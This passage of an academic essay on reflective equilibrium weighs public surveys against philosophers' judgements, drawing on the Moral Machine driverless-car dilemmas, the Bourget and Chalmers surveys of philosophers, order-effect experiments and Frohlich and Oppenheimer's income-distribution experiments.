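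David Miller would use the public's general principles and set aside many of its reactions to particular cases, which he regards as more superficial. He wants a theory of justice to state more clearly and systematically what people already believe. He would presumably conclude that the public opposes extra rewards for talent, whereas someone who followed the early Rawls would conclude from the same study that the public favours them.

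In "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" (1951), Rawls proposed collecting the considered judgements of competent judges, people who are impartial, know the relevant facts, understand the interests at stake sympathetically, and try hard to overcome their prejudices. He thought their judgements were more likely than any one individual's to contain our shared sense of right and wrong. None of these qualities depends on the verdict a judge reaches. If Rawls had counted people as competent only when they agreed with his principles, their agreement could not have supported those principles. The judges also had to reach their verdicts without consciously applying a principle. Rawls later restricted himself to the views of author and reader, which is one reason why, as Baderin admits, he doesn't fit neatly into any one row of her table.

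### Why the public should judge the cases

Baderin defends a version of the early Rawls's position. Suppose a philosopher has argued for twenty years that we should save the greater number and now considers a new rescue case. She may reach her verdict by applying her principle, perhaps without noticing. If she does, the verdict will fit the principle but give it no independent support. Someone who has never heard of the debate is more likely to react to the case itself.

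Philosophers are prone to letting their principles shape their verdicts about cases, partly because they know which principle each case is supposed to favour, and some have a professional or emotional stake in the result. Bryce Huebner and Marc Hauser argue that this happened with Judith Jarvis Thomson's verdicts about self-sacrifice. Christopher Hitchcock compares members of the public to the independent coders who classify observations in an experiment without knowing what the scientist hopes to find. Asking philosophers who work on other topics would help a little, but Baderin thinks the public are better placed to judge the cases independently.

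Baderin still leaves the reconciling to philosophers, because she thinks they are better at seeing how cases bear on principles. The philosopher starts from the majority's verdict on each case and may revise it later, more readily if the public was divided. But Baderin says a philosopher who rejects the public's verdict whenever it conflicts with her own theory isn't seriously using reflective equilibrium.

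Daniels and Scanlon suggest a simpler arrangement, in which people reflect separately and then compare their results. Baderin replies that once people look for the point where they diverged, as Scanlon advises, they are already reflecting together.

Her proposal uses the public as a source of judgements rather than as a test of the conclusion. If a philosopher designs a principle to fit the public's verdicts on ten cases, the public's agreement with it on those cases is unsurprising. Trying the principle on new cases or new people would tell the philosopher more. Gustavsson and Lindblom notice the same problem when policymakers use public opinion to choose between two equally good options. Public values may already have helped to produce the tie, in which case policymakers would be counting them twice.

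### Programming driverless cars

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, turn a similar idea into a procedure for making policy. Policymakers and ethicists still weigh intuitions against principles, but they use the public's intuitions instead of their own. The main example is what a driverless car should do if it cannot avoid hitting somebody.

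Savulescu and colleagues use the Moral Machine, an online game in which Edmond Awad's team collected more than 40 million responses to dilemmas about whom a driverless car should save. Players generally preferred to save people over animals, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. They also tended to save women over men and people of high social status over people of low status.

Savulescu and colleagues would next remove answers that are unreliable or unrepresentative, which they call laundering. They would exclude intuitions that depend on a passing mood, the wording of a question or the order of the cases. They also want participants to understand the question and have time to think, and they would use what people do to correct what people say in surveys. For example, fewer than 45 per cent of pregnant women say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but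 more than 90 per cent of women who receive the diagnosis do so. It is debatable whether this correction brings us closer to people's considered judgements, because a decision made under pressure may go against a person's own values.

The Moral Machine's players chose to take part, and many were men in their twenties and thirties. But about 490,000 players gave details about themselves, and Awad's team found that none of the six characteristics it examined, including age, income and religious views, reversed any of the preferences. Players also gave similar answers whether they relied on pictures or text. Savulescu and colleagues conclude that the answers are probably close to considered judgements. This conclusion seems too strong, since people can have the same snap reaction to words and pictures, and even a huge sample may leave out the kind of person who would never play such a game.

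**Comparing them with moral theories.** Savulescu and colleagues then ask which theories would support each preference. They also include a preference for saving people without disabilities, which comes from another survey:

| Public preference | Utilitarians | Contractualists | Strict Kantians | What follows for policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives | agree | agree | would give everyone an equal chance | strong claim to shape policy |
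| Younger people | agree | agree if the age gap is large | disagree | needs more deliberation |
| Women over men | disagree | disagree | disagree | dismiss |
| People without disabilities | depends how disability affects well-being | perhaps, if the disability is very severe | disagree | unsettled |

The contractualists in the table choose a rule without knowing which of the people they will be. If a car can save either five people or one, someone who might be any of the six has a 5 in 6 chance of surviving under a rule that saves the five, and a 1 in 2 chance under a coin toss. In a survey about a similar choice, 107 out of 109 people preferred to save the five, and two chose the coin.

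Citizens' juries may discuss the issue first, if there is time and money. Policymakers then decide how to apply the results, with advice from lawyers, ethicists, technical experts and members of the public. A preference has more weight if many people share it and several theories support it.

This differs from reflective equilibrium as Rawls described it, because the policymakers don't revise the theories. They accept or reject a preference according to how many theories support it, so the outcome depends a good deal on which theories are on the list. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, Savulescu (2025) gives a later account in which people may modify either the theories or the intuitions. He admits that it isn't clear how they should decide which to modify.

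Savulescu also discusses a survey about ventilators, in which people preferred to give another twenty years of life to a 35-year-old rather than a 50-year-old. A utilitarian has no reason to prefer either, because the benefit is the same. Savulescu suggests that the younger patient deserves more because she has had less of a good life so far. That may be right, but with enough principles to choose from, policymakers could find support for most popular preferences. For their own ventilator guidelines, he and Dominic Wilkinson surveyed the public extensively but did not try to bring public values and moral theories into equilibrium.

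Driverless cars also show that people may approve of a policy but be less willing to buy a car that follows it. Savulescu and colleagues describe an earlier survey of about 2,000 people in which 76 per cent thought cars should save the most lives, even though passengers might die. But on a scale up to 100, they rated their willingness to buy such a car at 19, compared with 50 for a car that protected them and their families. They also said they would be less likely to buy a driverless car if the government required it to save the most lives.

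### When the majority is wrong

For long periods, most people in many societies believed that women should be subordinate to men, or that the authorities should punish heretics. A reformer's conclusion that they were wrong would have failed a test of public opinion at the time. Defenders of a public test can reply that public judgement is evidence that other evidence may outweigh. Savulescu and colleagues would dismiss a popular view if most reasonable moral theories rejected it. But the people who decide which theories are reasonable grew up in the same society as everyone else and may share its errors. Gabriel similarly thinks it would be wrong to tie AI too closely to present morality, since we may be making grave moral mistakes without knowing it.

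Gustavsson and Lindblom draw a more practical lesson from Elizabeth Anderson's work on the abolition of slavery. Anderson argues that people find it very hard to avoid bias when they hear only from their own social group. A survey of free citizens in a slave society would have shown what slaveholders and their neighbours thought, and adding more free citizens would not have corrected the bias. The sample has to include the people a rule burdens, and researchers should report those people's answers separately, because a small group's objections can disappear in an average.

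Another worry is that experts may judge moral cases better than the public does. Philosophers have thought about these cases for longer, and they know distinctions that other people miss. Someone who says a man is responsible for an accident may mean only that he should be punished for it. Someone else may say it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge because she doubts his body would stop a trolley. Researchers can reduce such confusion by explaining the case and checking that people understand it.

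Baderin doubts that philosophers have much special skill in judging cases. The order in which cases are presented affects philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's, even when the philosophers specialise in ethics. People usually become experts by getting quick, clear feedback. A chess player soon discovers that a move was bad, but nobody can show a philosopher that her verdict on the trolley problem was false. This evidence doesn't prove that the two groups are equally reliable, since philosophers could be just as sensitive to order and still make fewer mistakes of other kinds. But whatever advantage philosophers have, they should be able to explain some of it. If they have seen an important reason that others missed, at least some people should change their minds when they hear it.

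Daniels objected to admitting only widely shared judgements at the start of reflection, because this would require agreement at the outset when it should be a result of reflection. In a society where nearly everyone accepts slavery, a reformer's judgement that it is wrong would never be considered. The objection applies less to Baderin's proposal, which allows the philosopher to overturn the majority later, though the reformer still begins at a disadvantage. The objection mostly disappears if the public's role is to test a conclusion that the group has already reached, because the reformer can then work out what her judgement implies before anyone asks whether others agree.

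### Who screens the screeners

Screening is harder to defend, because it may let the experts' moral opinions back in when they decide which public judgements count as data. Savulescu and colleagues say that someone who regards disability as a mere difference could dismiss the preference for saving people without disabilities as prejudice, and perhaps remove it before comparing public judgements with moral theories. They also expect screening to remove some views that no reasonable theory supports. If the experts remove the judgements that conflict with their theories, the remaining judgements will fit those theories better.

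Suppose 600 people out of 1,000 reject a conclusion and 400 accept it. If a researcher decides that half of those who reject it are prejudiced and removes them, 700 people remain, and the share who accept the conclusion rises from 40 to 57 per cent.

Other procedures also have this problem. *A systematic review of empirical bioethics methodologies* (Davies, Ives and Dunn, 2015) examined 32 ways of combining evidence about people's views with ethical argument. In every one that used reflective equilibrium, the researchers consulted other people and then drew the moral conclusion themselves. Davies and colleagues point out that a different researcher could reason just as coherently from the same answers and reach a different conclusion. The main alternative is for participants and researchers to reach the conclusion together, but then nobody outside the discussion has tested it.

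Researchers can reduce the problem by screening people based on the conditions in which they judge, regardless of their verdicts. For example, they might exclude anyone who misremembers the facts of a case. If they set these rules before seeing the answers and publish the results with and without the exclusions, readers can see how much the exclusions changed them.

It will sometimes be hard to tell whether a verdict should be discounted. Baderin suggests that if people's verdicts closely follow their social class, self-interest may be distorting them. But poor people who oppose a cut in benefits may also know better than anyone else what it would do. McPherson's objection to discounting what oppressed people think about oppression applies here too, so such a pattern is a reason to investigate the verdicts rather than exclude them.

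### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs reasoners who start with different views, and the researchers should record these views before any discussion. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the discussion produced the agreement or the members already agreed. Several groups should work on the same question and take the cases in different orders, because a single group can't reveal path dependence. If the groups reach similar conclusions, the order probably didn't matter much.

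The reasoners should also predict in writing how the public will respond, and say what result would count against their conclusion. Otherwise they can fit almost any result to their conclusion, by taking agreement as evidence that their reasoning was sound and disagreement as evidence that the public is biased. A survey is still needed even if philosophers think they can predict the public's judgements, because Baderin reports that the evidence about their accuracy is limited and mixed.

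The public sample must exclude anyone whose judgements helped shape the conclusion. Researchers should ask its members for their views before and after they hear the group's reasons and the best objections. James Fishkin's deliberative poll is a useful model for this. According to Gustavsson and Lindblom, participants answer a survey, read arguments for and against the competing policies, discuss the issue in small groups over a long weekend, and then answer the same survey again. They warn that there are often few participants and that some people can't spare a weekend.

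A comparison group should answer the questions twice without hearing the reasons, since people may change their answers just because they have had more time or have seen the news. This comparison still won't fully separate good reasons from merely persuasive ones. It helps to have someone who rejects the conclusion present the objections, and to ask people again a few months later. Researchers should also ask separately whether people think the conclusion is right and whether they could live under a rule based on it.

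### An invented example of unanimity

In a hypothetical example, a university asks ten people to consider whether the law should let people sell a kidney. It recruits them from a pool of researchers, 90 per cent of whom already think sales should be legal. After a month of discussion, all ten agree that they should be, and the university announces that careful reflection supports a legal market.

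If the ten were chosen independently from a pool in which 90 per cent favoured a market, and nobody changed her mind, they would all agree about 35 per cent of the time, because 0.9<sup>10</sup> is about 0.35. The chance that at least nine favoured a market at the start is about 74 per cent. In most such panels, then, there is at most one person to persuade, and she may give way because she is outnumbered. Unanimity may therefore reflect the views already in the pool and be very weak evidence about the quality of the arguments.

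Suppose that only 30 per cent of the public favour a market. The chance that ten people chosen independently would all favour it is about six in a million (0.3<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.000006). If a panel of ten ordinary people ended in unanimous support, something in the discussion almost certainly produced that unanimity, perhaps a good argument, a slanted briefing or a forceful chairman.

The university could instead recruit five people who favour a market and five who oppose it. If they all ended up in favour, at least five would have changed their minds. Running several such panels, each with a different chairman and order of cases, would make it less likely that one chairman or one ordering had produced the result.

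The panels then predict that at least half the public will agree with them after hearing their reasons. Researchers choose 1,000 people at random, and 30 per cent of them favour a market at first. Half hear the reasons and the objections, and the other half hear neither. When the researchers ask again, support is 55 per cent among those who heard the arguments and 32 per cent among the rest. The prediction has come true, and the 23-point gap is well outside the margin of error, which is about 6 points for groups of this size. If support had been 33 per cent among those who heard the arguments, the researchers would have found no sign that the reasons persuade people outside the panels.

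The result would be evidence that the reasons can persuade people who did not start out in favour. It would not settle whether parliament should create the market. If 60 per cent of those who heard the arguments also said they could not accept a law allowing kidney sales, some of them must think selling a kidney should be legal in principle but not trust anyone to run the market. Legislators would have to take that seriously even if they were convinced the panels were right.

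## Philosophers' views compared with public opinion

Professional philosophers are the closest we have to a large group of people who have reflected on moral questions for years. If reflection leads people to the same conclusions, philosophers should agree with one another more than other people do, or at least agree more over time. They are an imperfect sample, though, because they chose the profession, mostly had similar training and read one another's work.

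### How philosophers divide

In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report the best-known survey of philosophers' views. In late 2020 they invited 7,685 people, drawn from regular faculty in six English-speaking countries and philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. Of these, 1,785 (23 per cent) completed the survey. About three-quarters of the respondents were men, more than half worked in the United States, and 1,430 identified with the analytic tradition, which dominates English-speaking departments.

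One question was about the three main families of moral theory. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, deontologists think that duties or rights can forbid an act even if it would have the best results, and virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. Respondents could accept or lean towards more than one:

| Theory | Chose it, alone or with others | Chose only this one |
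|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Deontology | 32.1% | 19.7% |
| Consequentialism | 30.6% | 21.4% |

Two philosophers picked at random from those who chose a single theory have about a 66 per cent chance of disagreeing. The maximum with three options is 67 per cent, so these philosophers are about as divided as they could be.

These labels are broad, and people with different theories may still agree about what to do, as Parfit hoped. Philosophers largely agree on some practical questions. In the same survey, 82 per cent said abortion in the first three months is permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 75 per cent said capital punishment is impermissible. They split almost evenly on eating meat, with 48 per cent accepting it and 45 per cent favouring vegetarianism or veganism.

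Much of the agreement on abortion may be due to who becomes a philosopher. Belief in God was one of the best predictors of respondents' answers on abortion (a correlation of −0.65 with thinking it permissible), and only 19 per cent of respondents were theists. If more philosophers believed in God, the majority who think abortion permissible would probably be smaller, even if the profession reasoned just as carefully.

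Most philosophers do not seem to expect evidence alone to produce agreement. When Bourget and Chalmers asked whether two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, 70 per cent said yes.

### Change since 2009

Bourget and Chalmers had run a shorter survey in 2009, so they could look for change. They compared leading departments in the two years, and also compared the answers of people who took part both times. For this purpose they counted only people who chose exactly one option:

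| Answer | Departments, 2009 | Departments, 2020 | Same people, 2009 | Same people, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 25.9% | 22.5% | 22.8% | 20.8% |
| Consequentialism | 23.6% | 21.3% | 29.4% | 23.7% |
| Virtue ethics | 18.2% | 18.2% | 16.0% | 18.7% |
| Turn the trolley | 68.2% | 66.2% | 74.8% | 67.4% |
| Don't turn the trolley | 7.6% | 11.9% | 6.2% | 10.7% |

Philosophers did not move towards a single theory. Among those who answered twice, consequentialism lost the most support. Virtue ethics gained less than half as much as consequentialism lost, and more people chose no single theory. That increase may be partly due to the 2020 form, which made it easier to endorse several answers.

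Philosophers seem to have become more divided on the trolley case. Among those who took part in both surveys and gave a definite verdict, the chance that two picked at random would disagree rose from 14 to 24 per cent.

A change to the questionnaire may explain much of this. In 2020 Bourget and Chalmers added a question about pushing a man off the footbridge, and some respondents saw it before the trolley question. Excluding those who gave some other answer, 89 per cent of people who saw the trolley question first would turn the trolley, compared with 78 per cent of those who saw the footbridge question first. One table in the paper seems to have its headings reversed, but the direction is clear from the text and a more detailed table. In 2009, when there was no footbridge question, the figure was 90 per cent, close to the 89 per cent in 2020, though the 2009 figure covers only leading departments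 and the 2020 figure covers a wider group.

Most other answers hardly changed. Among people who took both surveys, most swings were under two percentage points. Bourget and Chalmers say this fits the common impression that philosophers seldom change their views. The two surveys provide no evidence that philosophers are converging. They don't rule out very slow convergence, but anyone who expects it has to explain why eleven more years of professional reflection made so little difference.

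### Trolleys and the public

To compare philosophers with the public, we can use the Moral Machine, the online game about driverless cars. It also has a "classic" mode, in which players decide three trolley cases in random order. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed the answers of 70,000 players, with at least 200 from each country. The public figures below are averages across the countries:

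| Case | Philosophers, all answers | Philosophers with a definite verdict | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the trolley | 63% | 83% | 81% |
| Push the man | 22% | 28% | 51% |

On these figures, philosophers and the public agree about turning the trolley, but the public is much more willing to push the man. But the two groups answered different questions. Bourget and Chalmers summarised each case in a line, relied on philosophers to know the details, and asked what one ought to do. The players saw two pictures with a full description and had to say what "the man in blue" should do. They also had to pick one of the two actions, whereas philosophers could give another answer, and more than a fifth did.

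If Bourget and Chalmers had also forced a choice, between 63 and 87 per cent of philosophers would have turned the trolley, and between 22 and 44 per cent would have pushed the man. The public's 81 per cent is within the first range, but its 51 per cent is above the second. The forced choice therefore cannot explain the whole gap on the footbridge, although the fuller description might explain some of it.

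The players are also unrepresentative of the public. About 20,000 of them answered questions about themselves, and of these 75 per cent were men, 75 per cent were under 32 and 73 per cent had been to college. Their age probably affects the footbridge results, because Awad and colleagues cite other research in which people born after 1990 were more willing than older people to accept this kind of sacrifice.

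Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, made a fairer comparison by giving the same text to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person rated actions from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The philosophers rated both pushing the man and turning the trolley as very slightly less bad than the others did. Being a philosopher accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in either case. The philosophers' greater reluctance to push in the first comparison probably has more to do with the wording and the age of the players than with philosophy.

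In all 42 countries, players were most willing to turn the trolley and least willing to push the man. Their willingness fell in between for a third case, in which the side track loops back towards the five and the trolley stops only because it hits the person standing there (72 per cent would turn it). Philosophers also approve of turning the trolley much more than pushing. Many of them have theories about why the cases differ, but people who have never read those theories make the same distinction, so philosophers probably made it before they had the theories.

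Countries differed much more in how willing their players were to sacrifice anyone. Players were more willing in countries where people can easily make new friends and leave old ones, with a correlation of 0.67 for turning the trolley and 0.64 for pushing the man. Awad and colleagues suggest that where people cannot easily replace their friends, they avoid opinions that might make them seem untrustworthy, and other studies have found that people trust someone less if she endorses sacrifice. If this is right, present opinion on the footbridge case partly reflects social pressure, and a philosopher who asks whether the public accepts her conclusion will get different answers in Tokyo and New York.

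### Lives that might never exist

Population ethics is about how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. It is a useful test because most people have no settled opinion about it, while specialists have argued over it for decades. Bourget and Chalmers did not ask about it, so comparing philosophers' views with the public's requires other sources.

Suppose we score how well a life goes, with zero for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Ten billion people at 100 have a total welfare of one trillion. A trillion people at 2, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of two trillion. Anyone who thinks a higher total is better must prefer the second population. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, and many philosophers came to treat it as a reason to reject any theory that implied it.

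In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), Stéphane Zuber and 28 other scholars, mostly philosophers and economists, declared that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. They did not say that the conclusion is true, and they hold different theories themselves.

The joint statement shows agreement among people who started with different theories, but it is weak evidence that reflection produces agreement, because only people who agreed with it would have signed. Specialists who still think that the repugnant conclusion refutes any theory that implies it would have declined, and without a survey of the whole field we can't tell how many there are.

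*Population ethical intuitions* (2022), by Lucius Caviola and colleagues, reports nine experiments on what the public thinks. Participants thought it good to create a new happy person and bad to create a new unhappy one. Many philosophers have been attracted to a conflicting view, that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. Participants also thought that a population needs more happy people than unhappy people to be good overall, even when the happiness and the suffering are equally intense.

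When participants compared whole populations, they cared about both total and average welfare. Their concern for the average sometimes led them to strange judgments. Suppose a world has 1,000 people, each with a welfare of −100, and we could add another 1,000 at −50. This would raise the average from −100 to −75, but it would lower the total from −100,000 to −150,000 because the added people would also be miserable. In cases like this, participants tended to prefer the world with the added people.

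Caviola and colleagues also found that prompting participants to reflect strengthened their preference for the higher total. A little reflection therefore moved people towards the kind of theory that implies the repugnant conclusion, and away from one that implies that we should create misery. They might still reject the repugnant conclusion itself, because someone can prefer the higher total in an ordinary comparison but not when the numbers are as extreme as Parfit's.

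The two groups also answered different questions. Zuber and colleagues made a claim about how to judge theories, while the participants judged populations. A direct test would ask the public whether one repugnant result is enough reason to reject a theory that fits most of their judgements, though many people might find that harder to answer than whether they accept the repugnant conclusion.

### Whether order changes philosophers' minds

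Experiments found order effects among the public, but some philosophers doubted that the results applied to philosophers. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, describes this "expertise defence" as the argument that most of the early experiments tested people with no philosophical training and so showed little about trained judgement.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that changing the order of paired moral cases shifted professional philosophers' judgements about as much as those of two comparison groups. The pairs covered trolley problems, moral luck (such as two equally drunk drivers, only one of whom kills somebody), and the contrast between doing harm and failing to prevent it.

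At the end of the survey, philosophers judged whether it is worse to kill one person as a means of saving several than to kill one as a side effect of saving them. Those who say yes accept a version of the doctrine of double effect, the usual explanation of why someone may turn the trolley in the switch case but not push the man in the footbridge case. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), a blog post by Schwitzgebel, reports that 62 per cent of the philosophers who had seen the switch case first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who had seen the footbridge case first.

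The difference was larger when the order of the moral luck cases pushed in the same direction. When both pairs were ordered to make the cases in each pair look different, 70 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28 per cent when both were ordered to make them look alike. Among people with a doctorate in philosophy who specialised or were competent in ethics, the figures were 62 and 29 per cent. Schwitzgebel concludes that philosophers' skill in cases like these lies more in finding principles to justify verdicts they have already reached than in applying principles consistently.

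This would be a problem for reflective equilibrium, since the principles would be fitted to judgements that depended on how the cases happened to be presented. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study did not reproduce the finding about principles. Among philosophers, 59 per cent endorsed the doctrine after seeing the switch case first and 62 per cent after seeing it second. Their answers about another principle, on whether it matters that a harm is face to face, did depend on which cases they had read.

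The effect on judgements about cases did hold up. Everyone in the 2015 study rated the switch case and one other, in which the agent either pushes a man into the trolley's path or drops him there through a trapdoor. The average ratings, with philosophers and the other academics taken together, depended on the order:

| Action | Rating if seen first | Rating if seen second | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
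|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the trolley | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Dropping the man | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Pushing the man | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of answers, and psychologists usually regard 0.2 as small and 0.5 as medium. The effect on the switch case was therefore fairly large. It moved the average rating from the good side of the scale's midpoint, 4, to just on the bad side. People who have condemned the push apparently feel they should condemn turning the trolley too, for consistency, while people who have approved of turning it don't feel the same pressure to approve of the push.

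Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and variants of the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the rest and drew more distinctions between the cases, but the order affected them just as much. The order effect was also similar whether or not philosophers knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise on it, or said they had held a stable opinion about it before the study. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two cases the same when the switch case came first and 56 per cent when it came second. This shift was larger than among other philosophers, though the difference could be due to chance.

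Fifteen seconds is little time for reflection, and the experiment cannot show what would happen if someone spent a month considering the cases in one order and another month considering them in reverse. The results from philosophers who reported a stable opinion are more informative, because most had presumably formed it over years. But there were fewer of these philosophers, so the study could have missed a moderate improvement.

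Later findings are slightly more favourable to philosophers. In a 2021 study, Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested expert ethicists and members of the public for five biases. The ethicists showed some of these biases but did slightly better than the public in some cases. The trolley cases may also be unusually sensitive to the order in which they are presented. Bourget and Chalmers tested nine other pairs of related questions, such as those about belief in God and the apparent fine-tuning of the universe, and found no reliable order effect in any of them.

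The order in which cases are presented might also affect the profession as a whole. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, the philosopher Michael Otsuka suggested that philosophers might approve of turning the trolley in looping cases because Judith Jarvis Thomson introduced them alongside the ordinary switch case. When he taught undergraduates a footbridge case first, then one with both a footbridge and a loop, most of those who gave an opinion thought it wrong to kill the one person in either. If he is right, philosophers agree partly because of the order in which the literature happened to develop. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had looked quickly at published papers and found no strong relationship between the order in which authors present the cases and their conclusions.

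### Who enters philosophy, and what teaching does

When philosophers differ from the public, either reflection has changed their views or people with unusual views are more likely to become philosophers. A single survey cannot separate these explanations. The clearest example is the philosophy of religion, where 78 per cent of the specialists who took a side in Bourget and Chalmers's survey believed in God, compared with 17 per cent of other philosophers. Studying the arguments may have converted some of them, but believers also have an obvious reason to choose the subject. Bourget and Chalmers say that they cannot determine the direction of causation from their data.

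Philosophers also differ from other people in how they think. According to Schwitzgebel and Cushman, earlier researchers found that philosophers do better than others on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short maths problems with tempting wrong answers. In *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (2025), Michael Prinzing and Michael Vazquez found signs of both selection and training among American students. Those who later majored in philosophy already reasoned better when they arrived, but they still finished ahead of other students when the researchers adjusted for that initial advantage. This is evidence about reasoning skills, and people who reason well may still disagree about morality.

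*Reflection-Philosophy Order Effects and Correlations Across Samples* reports an experiment on whether reflection itself changes people's views. Participants answered questions about ten thought experiments from ethics and other parts of philosophy, and took a test of reflective thinking either before or after them. More reflective people answered some of the questions differently, but taking the test first, which should have made people more reflective, did not change their answers. The differences may therefore come more from the kind of person who tends to reflect than from reflection itself. However, taking a short test is a weak substitute for studying philosophy.

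Teaching is closer to what philosophers mean by reflection. In a study published in 2020, Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer randomly assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. Both groups read an article on their topic, could watch a related video, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the students who had studied eating meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the others.

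The students' behaviour changed too, according to campus restaurant receipts for 495 of them. Before the class, 52 per cent of the larger purchases in both groups included meat. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45 per cent among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52 per cent among those who had studied charity.

The students were randomly assigned to topics, so selection cannot explain the difference. The result also makes it more plausible that training accounts for some of the gap between ethicists and other philosophers. Bourget and Chalmers cite a survey in which 60 per cent of ethicists rated eating meat as morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers. But the students heard the case against meat from teachers who would grade them, so some may have been deferring to those teachers, though deference is less likely to explain what they bought for lunch.

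The class left the students more divided. If we group together everyone who did not call factory-farmed meat unethical, the chance that two students picked at random would disagree was 49 per cent among those who had studied meat and 41 per cent among those who had studied charity. The argument persuaded some students but not others, which moved opinion towards the ethicists' view and closer to an even split. A longer course might have persuaded the rest, or given them better arguments for eating meat.

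## Experiments in which ordinary people deliberate

Experiments with members of the public avoid some of the complications of studying philosophers, who chose their profession, and ethics students, who hear the arguments from someone who will grade them. The researchers decide who sits together and what they read, and they can ask for people's views before and after. In some experiments, people choose a rule without knowing how it will affect them. In others, they discuss an issue with people who share their politics, or with people who don't.

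### Choosing an income rule from behind a veil

People in Rawls's original position choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides their own circumstances from them so that they can't tailor the principles to their own advantage. Rawls argued that they would choose the difference principle, which makes the worst-off members of society as well off as possible. The economist John Harsanyi had considered a similar choice in the 1950s and concluded that people would maximise the welfare of the whole group.

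Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, thought that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed because each had tried to work out alone what a group of people with different lives would decide. They put real groups in a laboratory instead, and regarded what people choose under impartial conditions as evidence of what is fair. Each group consisted of five students from universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida or Warsaw. The students read about four principles for distributing income:

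- make the lowest income as high as possible (Rawls's principle)
- make the average income as high as possible (Harsanyi's)
- make the average as high as possible after guaranteeing everyone a minimum, which the group sets
- make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between the richest and the poorest

They practised on four possible distributions of yearly household income, each with five income classes. The averages below assume that the classes are equally large:

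| Distribution | Lowest income | Highest income | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $32,000 | $20,000 | $21,600 |
| 2 | $13,000 | $28,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| 3 | $14,000 | $31,000 | $17,000 | $21,200 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $21,000 | $6,000 | $18,200 |

Rawls's principle leads to distribution 4, Harsanyi's to distribution 1, a guaranteed minimum of $14,000 to distribution 3, and a maximum gap of $15,000 to distribution 2. The table shows why a guaranteed minimum might appeal. Moving from distribution 1 to distribution 3 raises the lowest income by $2,000 and lowers the average by only $400. Moving from distribution 3 to distribution 4 raises the lowest income by another $1,000 but lowers the average by $3,000.

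In the basic version, the students first passed a test on the four principles and made some practice choices for small sums of money. The group then discussed which principle to adopt, usually for about 25 minutes, and could add others to the list. If all five agreed in a secret ballot, their principle determined which set of payments the experimenters would use. Otherwise, the experimenters picked a set at random. Either way, each student then drew an income class by lot, so nobody knew during the discussion whether they would be rich or poor.

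Frohlich and Oppenheimer required a unanimous decision from 83 groups, and 76 reached one. The seven that failed were all in Warsaw, where the experimenters had mistakenly asked groups to stop and vote after five minutes. Among the 81 groups that chose a principle, 78 per cent chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum. Ten groups chose the highest average income with no minimum, and only one chose Rawls's principle.

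Rawls's principle did badly even though some versions of the experiment should have favoured it. In one, the practice problems had lower minimums and higher maximums, to make poverty look worse. In another, each student began with a $40 credit and the group decided how to divide losses from it, because people tend to dislike losing money more than they like gaining it. Frohlich and Oppenheimer also ran a version that never mentioned justice, in case students were trying to sound fair to please them.

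Transcripts of the discussions show that many students didn't want anyone to go hungry, and some added that poverty causes crime, which harms everyone. They also worried that a high minimum income would discourage work, and most saw no reason to limit how much anyone could earn. The philosopher R. M. Hare had made a similar argument against Rawls. He said that people insure their houses because a fire could ruin them, but that this gives them no reason to make the worst outcome as good as possible regardless of what they give up.

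### What the students already thought

Before the discussion, each student had ranked the four principles and said how confident she was in the ranking. Frohlich and Oppenheimer converted these answers into scores, which were higher for stronger support. In groups that later chose the guaranteed minimum, that principle already had a mean score of 24.7, compared with 16.3 for the highest average and 7.9 for Rawls's principle. Even in groups that chose the highest average, the guaranteed minimum scored 20.9, close behind the highest average at 22.3.

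Frohlich and Oppenheimer found this reassuring, because it suggested that the groups had chosen what their members wanted and that the procedure had not pushed them into it. But it means that many groups were close to agreement before anyone spoke, so their unanimity is weak evidence that discussion makes people agree. The list of principles also made agreement easier, because it contained a ready-made compromise between Rawls and Harsanyi, and the students could set the minimum wherever they liked.

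The students in Warsaw lived under communist rule. They were about two years older than the North Americans on average, financed their studies differently, and were more inclined to think that a person's lifetime income depends on luck. None of these differences predicted which principle a group chose. This counts against a crude version of the claim that people's conclusions depend on their starting points, in which nationality or social position decides the outcome. However, all the participants were university students, and Frohlich and Oppenheimer did not ask anyone else whether they accepted the groups' choices.

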